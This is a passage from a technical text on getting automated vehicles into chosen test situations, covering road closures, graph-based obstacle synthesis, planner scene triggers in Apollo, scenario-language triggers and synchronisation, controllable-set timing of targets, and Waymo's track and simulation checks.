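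Closing the wide road works with any vehicle, since the tester needs no access to the software. If the vehicle can detect the barrier from the junction, it can turn straight into the alley. If the barrier is round a bend, the vehicle has to turn back, and then reaches the alley from another direction with the blocked road stored in its memory.

A map edit should remove only the connection that the route search uses. If the tester also deletes the kerbs and walls that the software compares with its lidar data, the vehicle may lose track of its position. Even with the right edit, the cameras will still show an open road, and a planner that gives sensor data priority over the map may take it anyway.

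Planner costs are easy to change in simulation, but a poorly chosen change can also alter the driving under test. Suppose the planner chooses the route with the lowest total of driving time in seconds plus a penalty for driving close to walls. The wide road takes 60 seconds and has no penalty. The alley route takes 40 seconds, plus a penalty of 1.5 for each of the alley's 20 metres, for a total of 70. If the tester cuts the penalty to 0.9 per metre, the total falls to 58 and the vehicle takes the alley. But the same penalty keeps the vehicle away from the walls and from anyone standing in a doorway, so the altered vehicle may pass closer to them than the real one would. Adding a fixed penalty of 11 to the wide road instead raises its total to 71, so the vehicle takes the alley without any change to how it drives there.

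### Testing the choice between two routes

Closing the wide road lets a tester check whether the vehicle drives safely through the alley. Because only one route is left, the run cannot show whether the vehicle chooses sensibly between two routes that its planner scores almost equally, or whether it keeps switching between them. At most, the vehicle might hesitate between entering the alley and stopping.

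To test the choice, the tester has to leave both routes open and make their travel times nearly equal. Suppose the planner's estimate of the difference in travel time varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that these errors are independent. If the wide road is 6 seconds quicker, the planner chooses the alley in about one plan in 740, and the tester has a 7% chance of seeing this at least once in an approach with 50 plans. If the wide road is 1 second quicker, the planner chooses the alley in 31% of plans, and the vehicle changes its route about 21 times per approach on average. A planner that carries over its previous plan would change less often, but the tester would still have to look for the problem where the travel times are close.

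The tester can finely adjust the difference in travel time between the two routes by moving the destination, without changing the software, the map or the streets. The two routes form a loop, so moving the destination 5 m along it makes one route 5 m longer and the other 5 m shorter. If the vehicle travels at 5 m/s on both routes, the difference changes by 2 seconds. The tester can repeat the run at several destinations and plot how often the vehicle takes the alley for each one, much as Bulat and colleagues did for the width of a gap between parked cars.

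### Handing over at the start

When a person or robot drives the vehicle to the start, the tester can set its speed and position directly. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Start the ADS well before the handover, so that it tracks objects and estimates its position in the background while the person or robot drives.
2. Approach along a marked line and hold the specified speed for the last few seconds.
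3. Engage the ADS at a marked point, and log the moment at which it takes control.
4. Check that its first plan leads into the alley, and stop the vehicle if it does not.
5. Start the test only when the vehicle has finished correcting its course.

The marked point is a compromise between controlling the route and giving the ADS time to settle. If the turn-off to the wide road is 25 m before the mouth of the alley, the tester has to hand over after the turn-off, or the vehicle may still take the wide road. At 5 metres per second, this leaves 5 seconds before the vehicle enters the alley. If the ADS started only at the handover, a localisation error that fades with a time constant of 10 seconds would still be 61% of its original size (e^−0.5) at the entrance. Running the ADS in the background in the first step avoids this, provided it keeps its estimates when it takes control.

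The approach also affects the result. In the example alley, the vehicle has 50 cm to spare on each side. If the driver hands over control with the vehicle 20 cm to the left of the line the ADS would normally take, the vehicle may still be steering back to the right as it enters. A driving robot makes this offset the same on every run but does not remove it. The tester can reduce it by closing the wide road for a few runs, recording how the ADS approaches the alley by itself, and having the driver or robot copy that speed and line.

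Placing the vehicle by hand avoids the moving handover, but the software's position estimate may still be where the vehicle was before the crew moved it. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem. The tester should check the estimated position against a reference instrument's reading before the start. Hand placement also cannot produce a moving start, so it is better suited to testing whether the vehicle can find a path through the alley than how it slows down for the alley.

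### Placing obstacles on a graph

Closing one road is enough when there are only two, but on a larger site the vehicle may have dozens of ways round the alley. A tester who blocks them one by one may also block the last route to the goal. *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) treats choosing what to block as a graph problem. *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis at the California Institute of Technology, develops the method in full. Its motivating example is a parking test from the DARPA Urban Challenge, in which the organisers arranged barriers and parked cars so that a vehicle could not drive straight into its space and had to reverse and pull forward repeatedly to correct its angle.

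Each node in the graph is a state that the vehicle can be in, such as a street or a combination of position and heading, and each edge is a move from one state to another. The tester blocks a set C of edges so that at least one route to the goal remains and every remaining route passes through the chosen states in the chosen order.

A small example can be worked by hand. The vehicle can make the following moves:

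- from the start S to junction J or junction K;
- from either junction into the alley A or the wide road W;
- from W to the goal G;
- from A into one of two streets, P or Q, and from either street to G.

This gives 11 moves and six routes. Two of the routes, S–J–W–G and S–K–W–G, avoid the alley, so the obstacles have to break both. Three ways of doing this are:

| Moves blocked | Routes left | Routes that share no move | Score |
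|---|---|---|---|
| W to G | 4 | 2 | 2 − 1/11 = 1.91 |
| J to W and K to W | 4 | 2 | 2 − 2/11 = 1.82 |
| S to K and J to W | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2/11 = 0.82 |

The third column gives the maximum flow F, which is the largest number of routes that can run side by side without sharing a move. The method uses it to measure how much freedom the vehicle keeps. The score comes from a later chapter of the thesis, *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, and equals

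F − |C| / |E|,

where |C| is the number of blocked moves and |E| the number of all moves. Since the fraction never exceeds one, the search first keeps as many separate routes as possible and then uses as few obstacles as it can.

The best-scoring solution blocks only the far end of the wide road, so the vehicle can still drive into the road and must then turn round to get out. The method permits this because it assumes that the vehicle can reverse any move except the final one into the goal. A tester who does not want to test U-turns should choose the second solution, although it needs an extra barrier.

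For larger graphs, the 2021 method repeatedly searches for routes that bypass the chosen states and blocks at least one move on each, without cutting the routes it has selected to keep. It may have to examine every combination of routes, and in trials on random grids the average computing time grew exponentially with grid size. The thesis concludes that the method is impractical for larger examples. It also proves that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

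### Obstacles that respond to the vehicle

Fixed obstacles cannot force every behaviour. Suppose a vehicle starts in the middle of a corridor that is open at both ends, and must visit one marked spot on each side before it leaves. A fixed barrier beyond the left-hand spot would turn the vehicle back if it went left first, but if it went right first, it could leave without visiting the left-hand spot. The tester needs a barrier that closes whichever end the vehicle approaches first and leaves the other open.

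In 2022, Badithela, Graebener and colleagues added such barriers in *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*. Their graph records where the vehicle is and which parts of the test it has completed, so the same doorway can be blocked before the vehicle has visited the first spot and open afterwards. The tester calculates which moves to block at each stage before the run, then applies the blocks as the vehicle moves.

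The researchers tried the method on a Unitree A1, a four-legged walking robot. In one experiment, the robot had to fetch a "beaver" from a hallway and bring it back to the laboratory, and they wanted it to use a different door in each direction. The robot left by door 2. Once it reached the beaver, the testers shut that door, and the robot returned through door 1. No fixed arrangement could have forced this, because door 2 had to be open on the way out and shut on the way back.

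In another experiment, the researchers wanted the robot to jump, lie down and stand at least once each before it reached its goal. Lights at different heights indicated which movement might unlock a door. After each movement, the light turned green if the door was unlocked and red if it was still locked. The test program decided whether to unlock the door based on the movements the robot had already made. The robot never received the list of required movements. The method is therefore useful for testing manoeuvres as well as routes.

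*Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic* (Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, 2024) reformulated the calculation as a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method handles problems with thousands of these whole-number variables. The tester can use fixed obstacles, obstacles that appear and disappear, or a moving test agent that blocks a place by occupying it, such as a second vehicle that stops at the entrance to the wide road. If the agent could not reach the required positions in time, the method rules out that solution and searches for another.

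The researchers demonstrated these tests in simulation and on two four-legged robots. When the obstacles or agents responded to the robot, its path depended on its own decisions, but the test always led it into the intended situation, such as running low on fuel or crossing difficult ground. Floras, an open-source Python package, implements the method.

To keep the test fair, the tester may not block a move once the vehicle has begun it, and may never close every path to the goal that is known to the vehicle. The second rule applies even when a barrier will open once the vehicle has visited the alley. The planner has no information about the test's purpose and treats the barrier as permanent, so if every path appears blocked, the vehicle may reasonably stop trying to reach the goal.

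This approach suits a randomised planner well. The tester needs a model of the moves that the vehicle can make, but not of how it chooses between them. Let φ_sys stand for "the vehicle reaches its goal within the rules" and φ_test for "the vehicle passes through the states under test". For every possible run σ, the obstacles ensure that

if σ satisfies φ_sys, then σ satisfies φ_test.

The guarantee covers every route the planner might draw, so the tester does not have to control the seed to get the vehicle into the alley.

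The planner may fail to find a route even when the graph shows that one exists. In the earlier example, a planner with 300 candidates missed the alley in 5% of rounds. With the wide road closed, it would have no route in those rounds, and the vehicle might brake each time unless it kept its previous plan. A tester who sees a jerky approach should check the log for rounds without a route before blaming the brakes or the sensors.

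Road tests also raise difficulties that the robot experiments did not. An edge from the junction to the alley is valid only if the vehicle can make the turn, which depends on its size, speed and angle. Moving a barrier in front of a car is harder than shutting a laboratory door, because it takes time and may be dangerous. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that placing obstacles during a test can be hard in practice, which is one reason they later used moving agents.

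### Finding what triggers a manoeuvre

Some manoeuvres depend on a condition inside the planner that testers can't observe from outside the vehicle. For example, a vehicle may never creep forward at a junction because its software enters creeping mode only below a certain speed. Testers can find such conditions by reading the planner's code before they book a track.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) gets version 7.0 of Apollo to take the route or manoeuvre under test. Apollo's planner first classifies the traffic situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Each scene consists of stages, such as stopping, creeping and driving through, and each stage runs a series of tasks that calculate the path. The scene depends on the vehicle's own state and on fixed features such as signs and traffic lights, so a tester can select it by choosing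 the starting point and destination.

The researchers extracted 80 possible scene transitions from the code, including staying in the same scene. They could test only 30, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked markings for features such as yield signs and parking spaces. They then combined these transitions with one other vehicle, which could start in any of eight positions around the test vehicle and could cut in, pull out or keep its lane while holding its speed, accelerating or braking. After removing combinations that posed no threat, they had 32 types of behaviour.

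The combinations gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, repeatedly altering the most promising cases and keeping the best results. It scored each run by the distance between the vehicles and by how far the test vehicle strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. A run counted as hazardous if the vehicle collided, stood still for too long or failed its mission.

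Of 20,635 runs, 520 (2.5%) were hazardous. The researchers traced them by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. They patched four, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects. Given nine hours each, the full method found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the scenarios based on the code reduced the number to about seven. These counts are small, but they suggest that knowing the planner's structure helps about as much as a guided search.

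Several of the faults show how a small detail can prevent the manoeuvre that a tester wants. In one case, the vehicle was supposed to cross three lanes to reach its destination but never left the first. Before it considers a lane change, Apollo checks that the distance between the centres of the two lanes is less than half the width of each lane plus 0.3 m. With lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit was

3.5/2 + 3.5/2 + 0.3 = 3.8 m,

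and the measured distance was 3.88 m. The planner rejected the lane change without reporting why. No amount of repetition would have produced it, but if the map had given the width of both lanes as 3.6 m, the limit would have been 3.9 m and the lane would have passed the check.

Apollo also forbids lane changes near junctions, so a tester who wants it to overtake a stationary car should place that car well away from any junction. Otherwise Apollo will wait behind the car, as it did in 30 of the hazardous runs.

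None of the 20,635 runs in the same study exercised Apollo's creeping code. When Apollo turns right at traffic lights, it is supposed to stop, creep forward and then drive through, but it skips the creeping stage if its speed after the stop exceeds a threshold. With the vehicle settings that Kim and colleagues used, the speed always exceeded the threshold. Testers would have to change the settings to test the code, and would then be testing a slightly different vehicle. They could also ask whether the vehicle needs code that it never uses.

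Closing a road during a run can trigger another fault. When Apollo reroutes, it clears its planning history and classifies the scene again. In 48 runs, this led to a permanent stop near a stop sign. Apollo stops the vehicle by placing an imaginary wall at the stop line, and only the stop-sign scene can remove that wall. If the front of the vehicle had already crossed the line when the new route arrived, Apollo selected the lane-following scene instead and the wall stayed. A barrier that appears halfway through a test can therefore erase part of the initial state the tester prepared, or cause a failure unrelated to the alley.

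Kim and colleagues' runs exercised 84% of the planner's functions and 63% of its decision outcomes. These figures exclude code that is unreachable, needs different settings or handles scenarios beyond the study's scope, so the share of the whole planner is lower. The method also depends on code with named scenes and readable conditions. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a path has neither, so its testers have to find what triggers the manoeuvre by experiment.

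### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

A vehicle without manual controls has no steering wheel for a test driver or driving robot to turn. This affects even tests that have little to do with automated driving, such as the American test of electronic stability control, in which a machine turns the steering wheel in a set pattern at 80 km/h.

In May 2019, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for comments on six ways to check such vehicles against its safety standards:

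- let the ADS drive normally;
- have the vehicle carry out a pre-programmed manoeuvre in a test mode;
- control the vehicle from outside in a test mode;
- simulate the test;
- accept technical documents in place of a test;
- test a similar vehicle that has manual controls.

The best choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A pre-programmed manoeuvre suits a stability test, which concerns the brakes, the tyres and the software that controls them. In the alley, it would bypass the planner, just as a ready-made path does in a unit test. To test the planner, the tester has to let the ADS drive normally and direct it through the mission, the map or the obstacles.

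External control can still replace the driver who brings the vehicle to the start. An operator with a handheld controller drives it to the mark and then switches to the ADS. Delay in the radio link limits how accurately the operator can stop the vehicle. If the vehicle responds 0.2 seconds after the command and the operator makes no allowance for this, it must be moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second, or 1.8 km/h, to stop within 10 cm of the mark. The tester also has to check the log to confirm that the vehicle has left its test mode, because otherwise a speed limit or a disabled function could carry over into the run.

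A vehicle with manual controls is a good substitute for the driverless version only if its sensors, software and handling match. A steering column and pedals add weight, and a driver's seat may change where the manufacturer can mount sensors or computers. For the alley, the vehicle's width and the position of its sensors matter more than a few extra kilograms.

Without pedals, the safety driver also loses the usual means of stopping the vehicle. If an observer takes one second to press a stop button, a vehicle at 20 km/h travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and another 2.6 m while braking at 6 m/s². With 50 cm between the vehicle and the wall, the observer will often be too late, so the walls of a test alley should be made of foam or cardboard. They must still register as solid on the lidar and cameras, or the planner may treat the alley differently from a real one.

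In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lighting to vehicles without manual controls. Those standards cover equipment, so they don't specify how a tester should get such a vehicle into a chosen situation. Until a standard method exists, testers depend on the manufacturer for a test mode or an external controller. Without either, they can still close a road to limit the vehicle's choice of route.

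## Timing the other road users to a vehicle that sets its own speed

The planned encounter may not happen even if the vehicle takes the right route. If a pedestrian is supposed to step out in front of the vehicle halfway down the alley, both have to reach that point at the same time, but the tester controls only the pedestrian.

When testing a conventional car, testers can fix both its speed and that of the other road user. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) proposed a track test for automated vehicles at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, but still had the vehicle drive "at a required speed" while another car cut in ahead. Testers can't fix the speed this way if the vehicle sets its own.

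### Why a timetable fails

Suppose the tester releases the vehicle 200 m before the dummy's path, as in the earlier specification for a pedestrian crossing, and starts the dummy at a fixed time afterwards. The timing is based on the vehicle averaging 40 km/h and taking 18 seconds. If it averages 38 km/h, it arrives 0.95 seconds late, and by then the dummy has walked another 1.3 m, far enough to clear a vehicle 1.8 m wide. If the planner waits two seconds before setting off, the dummy is 2.8 m past the intended meeting point when the vehicle arrives.

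Encounters on a track can vary widely from run to run. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports 23 runs of seven test cases at GoMentum, a test track in California. In four runs of one case, the smallest distances the vehicle kept were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m. Anything below 2.5 m counted as unsafe, so the same case failed twice and passed twice. The distances alone don't show whether the variation came from poor timing or from a change in the vehicle's response.

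### Starting the target when the vehicle arrives

A trigger starts the target when the vehicle reaches a chosen state, whatever the time. In the pedestrian specification, the dummy starts when the vehicle's front is 40 m from the dummy's path, so delays before that point don't affect the timing. A vehicle that covers the 40 m at 38 km/h arrives only 0.19 seconds late, when the dummy is 26 cm from the intended meeting point.

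A distance trigger still depends on the vehicle covering those last 40 m at a particular speed. At 30 km/h the vehicle takes 4.8 seconds instead of the 3.6 it takes at 40 km/h, and the dummy is 1.7 m past the middle of the bonnet when the vehicle arrives. Triggering on time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) corrects for this. With a threshold of 3.6 seconds, the dummy starts when the vehicle is 40 m away at 40 km/h, or 30 m away at 30 km/h.

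Both triggers fail if the vehicle changes speed after the dummy has started. If the vehicle slows from 40 km/h at 1 m/s², it takes 4.5 seconds to cover the 40 m, and the dummy is 1.3 m too far along its path. A vehicle that stops before it reaches the trigger never starts the dummy, so the script needs a time limit and the tester needs a rule for handling these runs.

Testers commonly write triggers in a scenario language. ASAM (2026), a standards organisation, publishes OpenSCENARIO XML (version 1.4.0, May 2026), a file format for simulated traffic, and OpenSCENARIO DSL (version 2.2.0, March 2026). It lists proving grounds among the uses of OpenSCENARIO DSL. *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists the conditions that the simulation tool ScenarioRunner can evaluate, including distance, relative speed, time to collision and arrival at a position.

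According to ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, a trigger consists of groups of conditions and fires when every condition in at least one group is true. A tester could therefore start the dummy when the vehicle is within 40 m and travelling at 39 km/h or more, or when it is within 30 m at any speed.

A condition with a "rising edge" is true only at the moment its expression changes from false to true, and it always counts as false at the simulator's first check. If the vehicle is already 35 m away at that check, "within 40 m" never changes from false to true, so the dummy stays where it is, which spoils the run. The checks can also be too infrequent. At 20 checks a second, a vehicle at 40 km/h moves 56 cm between checks, far more than the 10 cm tolerance on the dummy's start.

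GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* describes another language with an explicit rule that the vehicle under test can activate a trigger, but a trigger can never act on that vehicle. This is because the language treats the ADS as a black box that receives only its initial conditions and mission.

### Synchronising actions

The tester can also keep adjusting the target's speed after it starts moving. ASAM's *7.4 Actions* defines a SynchronizeAction for this purpose. The tester specifies a reference vehicle, a position for that vehicle, a destination for the target and, optionally, the target's final speed. The simulator then regulates the target's speed so that both reach their positions at the same time. ASAM describes the aim as making situations repeatable despite flexible starting conditions and unpredicted behaviour, such as that of a human driver.

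The simplest rule sets the target's speed to its remaining distance divided by the vehicle's estimated time to arrival. If the vehicle is 30 m from the meeting point at 10 m/s and the target is 4.5 m away, the vehicle needs 3 seconds, so the target walks at 1.5 m/s. One second later, the vehicle has 20 m to go and slows to 8 m/s. It now needs 2.5 seconds, so the target, 3 m away, slows to 1.2 m/s.

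Suppose the vehicle now slows to 2 m/s when it is 10 m away, because it has detected the pedestrian and is yielding. The target, 1.5 m from the meeting point, slows to 0.3 m/s. If the vehicle slows further, so does the target, and they may end up waiting for each other. A real pedestrian would probably have crossed, so the synchronisation has removed the event that the vehicle was supposed to handle, even though it kept the timing right.

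The tester can avoid this by ending the synchronisation before the vehicle is likely to react. In ASAM's example of an interception, the target's destination lies just before a junction. The action ends when the target gets there, wherever the reference vehicle is. The target then drives into the junction at its own speed, and the vehicle under test still has a chance to avoid the target. The action also ends if the target cannot reach its destination.

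ASAM's *Add tolerances and steady state to Synchronize action* proposes extending the language with a final phase in which the target holds a constant speed, starting at a set distance or time before arrival. The simulator accounts for this phase in its earlier corrections, and makes no corrections during it. The proposal mentions Euro NCAP's emergency braking tests with pedestrians and cyclists as a use. A longer constant phase gives the vehicle's prediction software more natural motion to process, but leaves more time for the timing to drift. The proposal also adds tolerances, which ASAM's current *Class SynchronizeAction* defines as circles around the two positions, with radii in metres.

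A synchronising action changes only the target's speed along its route. Several actions can run together, for example to place four cars around the vehicle under test just before the car in front brakes. The language leaves the tester to determine whether the four cars can get there in time.

### Dividing the encounter into stages

A method from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden calculates this timing in advance. *Modelling and Control of Test-Scenarios for Validation of Autonomous Driving Functions* (Molina Acosta and Falcone, 2021) treats the vehicle under test as a leader that somebody else controls and the targets as followers. *Vehicle-in-the-loop validation of autonomous cars* (Molina Acosta, 2022), a thesis funded by Volvo Cars, explains the method in more detail. A central server receives the measured positions of the vehicle and the targets, and sends each target the path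 and speed to follow.

The tester first divides the scenario into stages. Each stage has limits on how the targets may move, assumed limits on how the vehicle will move, and a goal set, which is the range of positions and speeds that ends the stage. In the thesis's example, a vehicle turns left at a T-junction while a pedestrian target crosses the road the vehicle is turning into. The vehicle starts from rest 30 m before the point where their paths cross, and the target 10 m before it. These numbers are only illustrative.

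| Stage | Assumed motion of the vehicle | Permitted motion of the target | Goal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting off | 0–5 m/s, accelerating at 2–4 m/s² | 0–2 m/s, accelerating at 0.5–1 m/s² | Vehicle no more than 25 m from the crossing point |
| 2. Approach | 4–5 m/s, changing by up to 2 m/s² | 1–2 m/s, changing by up to 1 m/s² | Vehicle 15–20 m away, target 5–7 m away |
| 3. Crossing | As in stage 2 | As in stage 2 | Vehicle 5–10 m away, target within 1 m of the point |

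Let p_0, v_0 and a_0 be the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration along its path, and p_1, v_1 and a_1 those of the target. With time steps of length T, the motion is

p_0(t+1) = p_0(t) + T v_0(t) + ½T² a_0(t),

p_1(t+1) = p_1(t) + T v_1(t) + ½T² a_1(t),

v_1(t+1) = v_1(t) + T a_1(t).

The server can set only a_1, the target's acceleration. It treats the vehicle's speed v_0 and acceleration a_0 as a disturbance, much as an autopilot treats wind. It needs no prediction of what the planner will do, provided v_0 and a_0 stay within the assumed limits. The method therefore suits a randomised planner, since the limits can cover every speed profile the planner might draw.

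### Working backwards from the goal

In shorter notation, the motion is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ew(t), where x is the state, u the target's acceleration and w the disturbance. Let X be the permitted states, U the permitted accelerations and W the assumed disturbances. For a set of states S, the robust controllable set is

Pre(S) = {x in X : there is a u in U such that Ax + Bu + Ew is in S for every w in W}.

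Pre(S) contains every state from which the server can guarantee reaching S in one step. Applying Pre again gives the states from which the server can guarantee reaching S in two steps, and so on back to the start of the stage.

The crossing stage can be worked out by hand in one-second steps if the target can switch instantly between 1 and 2 m/s. The vehicle then covers 4 to 5 m in each step, and the target covers 1 to 2 m. One second before the encounter, the vehicle must be between 10 and 14 m away, because a fast vehicle that was closer would pass the 5 m mark too soon and a slow one that was farther away would not get within 10 m. The target can be up to 3 m away, because the server can have it walk at 2 m/s.

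| Time before the encounter | Vehicle's distance from the crossing point | Target's distance from the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5–10 m | Up to 1 m on either side |
| 1 s | 10–14 m | 0–3 m |
| 2 s | 15–18 m | 1–5 m |
| 3 s | 20–22 m | 2–7 m |
| 4 s | 25–26 m | 3–9 m |
| 5 s | 30 m | 4–11 m |
| 6 s | No distance works | – |

The target's range widens because the server chooses its speed, while the vehicle's range narrows because the plan has to work for every speed the vehicle might choose. The vehicle's 5 m range shrinks by 1 m for each second of warning, so the server cannot fix the moment of the encounter more than 5 seconds ahead. If the vehicle might drive at anything from 3 to 5 m/s, the limit falls to 2.5 seconds. Dividing the scenario into stages helps because each new stage starts from the vehicle's actual position. The gaps between the rows, such as 18 to 20 m, come from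 the long time step and disappear with shorter steps.

The same arithmetic shows that the thesis's second goal set is too loose. Suppose stage 3 begins with the vehicle 15 m away at 5 m/s. After 2 seconds it reaches the 5 m mark and leaves the final goal range. A target already walking at 2 m/s covers 4 m in that time, so it just gets within 1 m of the crossing point if it started 5 m away, but is still 3 m short if it started 7 m away. The 7 m start fails with a slower vehicle too, because even at 4 m/s the vehicle leaves the range after 2.5 seconds, with the target 2 m short.

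In general, if the vehicle is d_0 metres away, a target at 2 m/s can be certain of arriving in time only if its own distance d_1 satisfies

d_1 ≤ 1 + 2 × (d_0 − 5)/5 = 0.4 d_0 − 1.

This gives a limit of 5 m when the vehicle is 15 m away and 7 m when it is 20 m away. The limit is a diagonal of the second goal set, so only half of that set guarantees the encounter. From most of the other half, the result depends on how fast the vehicle drives. A target that enters stage 3 at 1 m/s needs a second to reach full speed and loses 0.5 m, which lowers the limit further. The tester should therefore aim for the part of the second goal set from which the third stage is feasible.

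### Keeping the run on course

The controllable sets show where the run has to stay. To keep it there, Molina Acosta and Falcone used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. The server works as follows:

1. It measures the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the target.
2. It predicts the vehicle's motion for the rest of the stage, assuming that its present speed and acceleration continue.
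3. It finds the sequence of target accelerations with the lowest cost, where the cost might penalise departures from a normal walking speed.
4. It accepts only plans whose next state lies in the next controllable set.
5. It sends the first acceleration to the target, then measures again and plans for one step fewer.

Because the prediction in the second step can be wrong, Molina Acosta describes a stricter fourth step, in which the next state must lie in the next controllable set for every permitted motion of the vehicle. If the run starts in the right set and the vehicle stays within its limits, a suitable acceleration then exists at every later step.

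In the hand calculation, if the vehicle is 16 m away and the target 4 m away with two seconds to go, any walking speed from 1 to 2 m/s brings the target within 3 m after one second, so the server can choose the most natural speed. If the target is 5 m away, only 2 m/s is fast enough.

Molina Acosta and Falcone tested the method in simulation, with two targets coordinated around a vehicle that attempted to overtake. According to the thesis, the results illustrate that the controller tolerates uncertainty in the vehicle's motion and keeps the targets within their set limits. The results do not show how well the method would work on a track, where radio delays and measurement errors also affect the targets.

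The guarantee depends on the assumed limits, and the behaviour under test may break them. In the crossing stage, the limits are a minimum speed of 4 m/s and maximum braking of 2 m/s². A vehicle that stops for the pedestrian breaks both, so the guarantee holds only until the vehicle reacts. A tester can choose realistic limits by recording several runs without any targets, and should end the last controlled stage before the vehicle is likely to respond.

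The calculation can also reject scenarios that would work, because it lets the vehicle's speed jump anywhere within its limits from one step to the next. In stage 1, the vehicle could then go from rest to 5 m/s at once and reach the 25 m mark after one second, when the target has covered only 0.5 m. The target is then 9.5 m from the crossing point and moving at 1 m/s, but would have to be within 8.5 m to be sure of arriving in time. A real vehicle accelerating at 4 m/s² up to 5 m/s takes 1.6 seconds to reach the mark. By then the target is 8.7 m away and moving at 1.6 m/s, where the limit is 8.9 m. Methods that restrict how quickly the vehicle's speed can change are less pessimistic but need more computation.

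The equations are also linear, which limits them to road users on fixed paths, where only progress along the path matters. If the vehicle might swerve or choose another street, the tester needs a more complex model or a way to restrict its routes, such as closing the wide road beside the alley.

The controllable sets also take a lot of computation. For each step backwards, the computer collects every combination of state and acceleration that leads to the next set. It then removes the acceleration and keeps the states, an operation called projection. The oldest projection method can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Molina Acosta identifies projection as the main bottleneck and recommends computing the sets before the run.

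### Tests in which the vehicle is the missing control

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, describe the same difficulty in more general terms. They write a test as

σ(t+1) = f(σ(t), u(t); ω(t)),

where σ is the state of all road users and their surroundings, u is everything that the tester can control, and ω is everything else that affects the result. Because u does not include the vehicle's steering, throttle or brakes, they compare the test to an underactuated system, meaning one with fewer controls than motions to be controlled. A crane that swings its load by moving only the trolley is an everyday example. Since the vehicle's actions are unknown but limited, they can go into ω with the other disturbances. So can tyre friction on a track, although in a simulator the tester can set it exactly and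 it belongs in u.

In this method, the tester picks a starting state, controls the other road users with a feedback rule, records the run and repeats this from many other states. The vehicle counts as safe in a set of states if runs that begin in the set never leave it, whatever permitted actions the other road users take and whatever disturbances occur. The tester can use the method to check a claim, such as that a vehicle is safe when it starts more than 5 m behind another car, or to search for the smallest distance at which this holds. Unlike the Chalmers method, which tests whether the tester can produce an encounter despite the vehicle's actions, this method tests whether the vehicle stays safe whatever the tester does.

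An earlier method by some of the same researchers makes the other cars pursue the vehicle. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* that a vehicle can easily escape a test in which the other cars follow fixed paths. Ten times a second, their program calculates whether the other car could get within a chosen distance of the vehicle in the next two seconds, whatever the vehicle did. If so, the program follows the plan that guarantees this. Otherwise, it usually assumes that the vehicle will continue its current manoeuvre and steers the other car towards the predicted position. Extra rules stop the other car from ramming the vehicle from behind in the same lane.

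In one simulation, the vehicle followed another car at 18 m/s. With the chosen distance set to 7 m, the program found a guaranteed plan after about 10 seconds, and the cars collided 2.1 seconds later. With 12 m, it found a guaranteed plan two seconds earlier, but the cars did not collide because the vehicle accelerated at 2.6 m/s², above the program's assumed maximum of 0.67 m/s². The Chalmers guarantee would also fail if the vehicle exceeded the limits assumed for it.

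Pursuit produces dangerous situations efficiently, but it gives the tester less control over the workload. Two vehicles that respond differently will face different manoeuvres from the other car, so their results are hard to compare. Pursuit is therefore better suited to searching for weaknesses than to testing one concrete scenario.

### How Waymo times an encounter

Waymo does much of the timing in software after the drive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff stage conflicts on a closed track, record the sensor data and build simulations from the recordings. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent. For example, if two vehicles cross a junction three seconds apart on the track, an engineer could reduce the gap to one second in the simulation.

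Before recording, the staff hold dry runs with only one road user moving at a time. They use these runs to mark a line that the other participants must not cross and the last point at which the responding vehicle can brake. At 40 km/h with braking at 6 m/s², the braking point would be 10.3 m before the line. The participants also practise leaving the area after the manoeuvre. The staff use mannequins if a conflict is too dangerous for people. If it is too dangerous or impractical for the track, engineers simulate the whole scene, including the sensor data.

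Waymo evaluates new software only in simulation, but checks the simulator against the track. Before each launch of a driverless service, it repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the software it plans to release, using soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the vehicle stays in automated mode even if it hits a mannequin. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenarios, the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated vehicle that is ahead has usually braked later or less, so the check favours a simulator that understates the software's performance.

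This check allows some timing error, provided the error makes the simulated vehicle look worse. It gives less assurance about individual scenarios, because the simulated vehicle may lag behind the real one in a minority of them. Waymo's software modules can also receive messages in a different order from run to run. When Kusano and colleagues repeated the evaluation about ten times, the 95th percentile of the change in score was 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. These scores are for groups of scenarios, so they can hide changes in individual ones, as NAVSIM's averages can.

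### Robot targets and simulated traffic at Mcity

Outside testers cannot usually modify a manufacturer's software or replay its sensor data. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore designed tests at Mcity that need only the vehicle's position and motion (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). For a cut-in, they specify the distance and speed difference between the two vehicles when the other car starts to change lanes. The vehicle under test can choose its own speed, and the other car adjusts to it.

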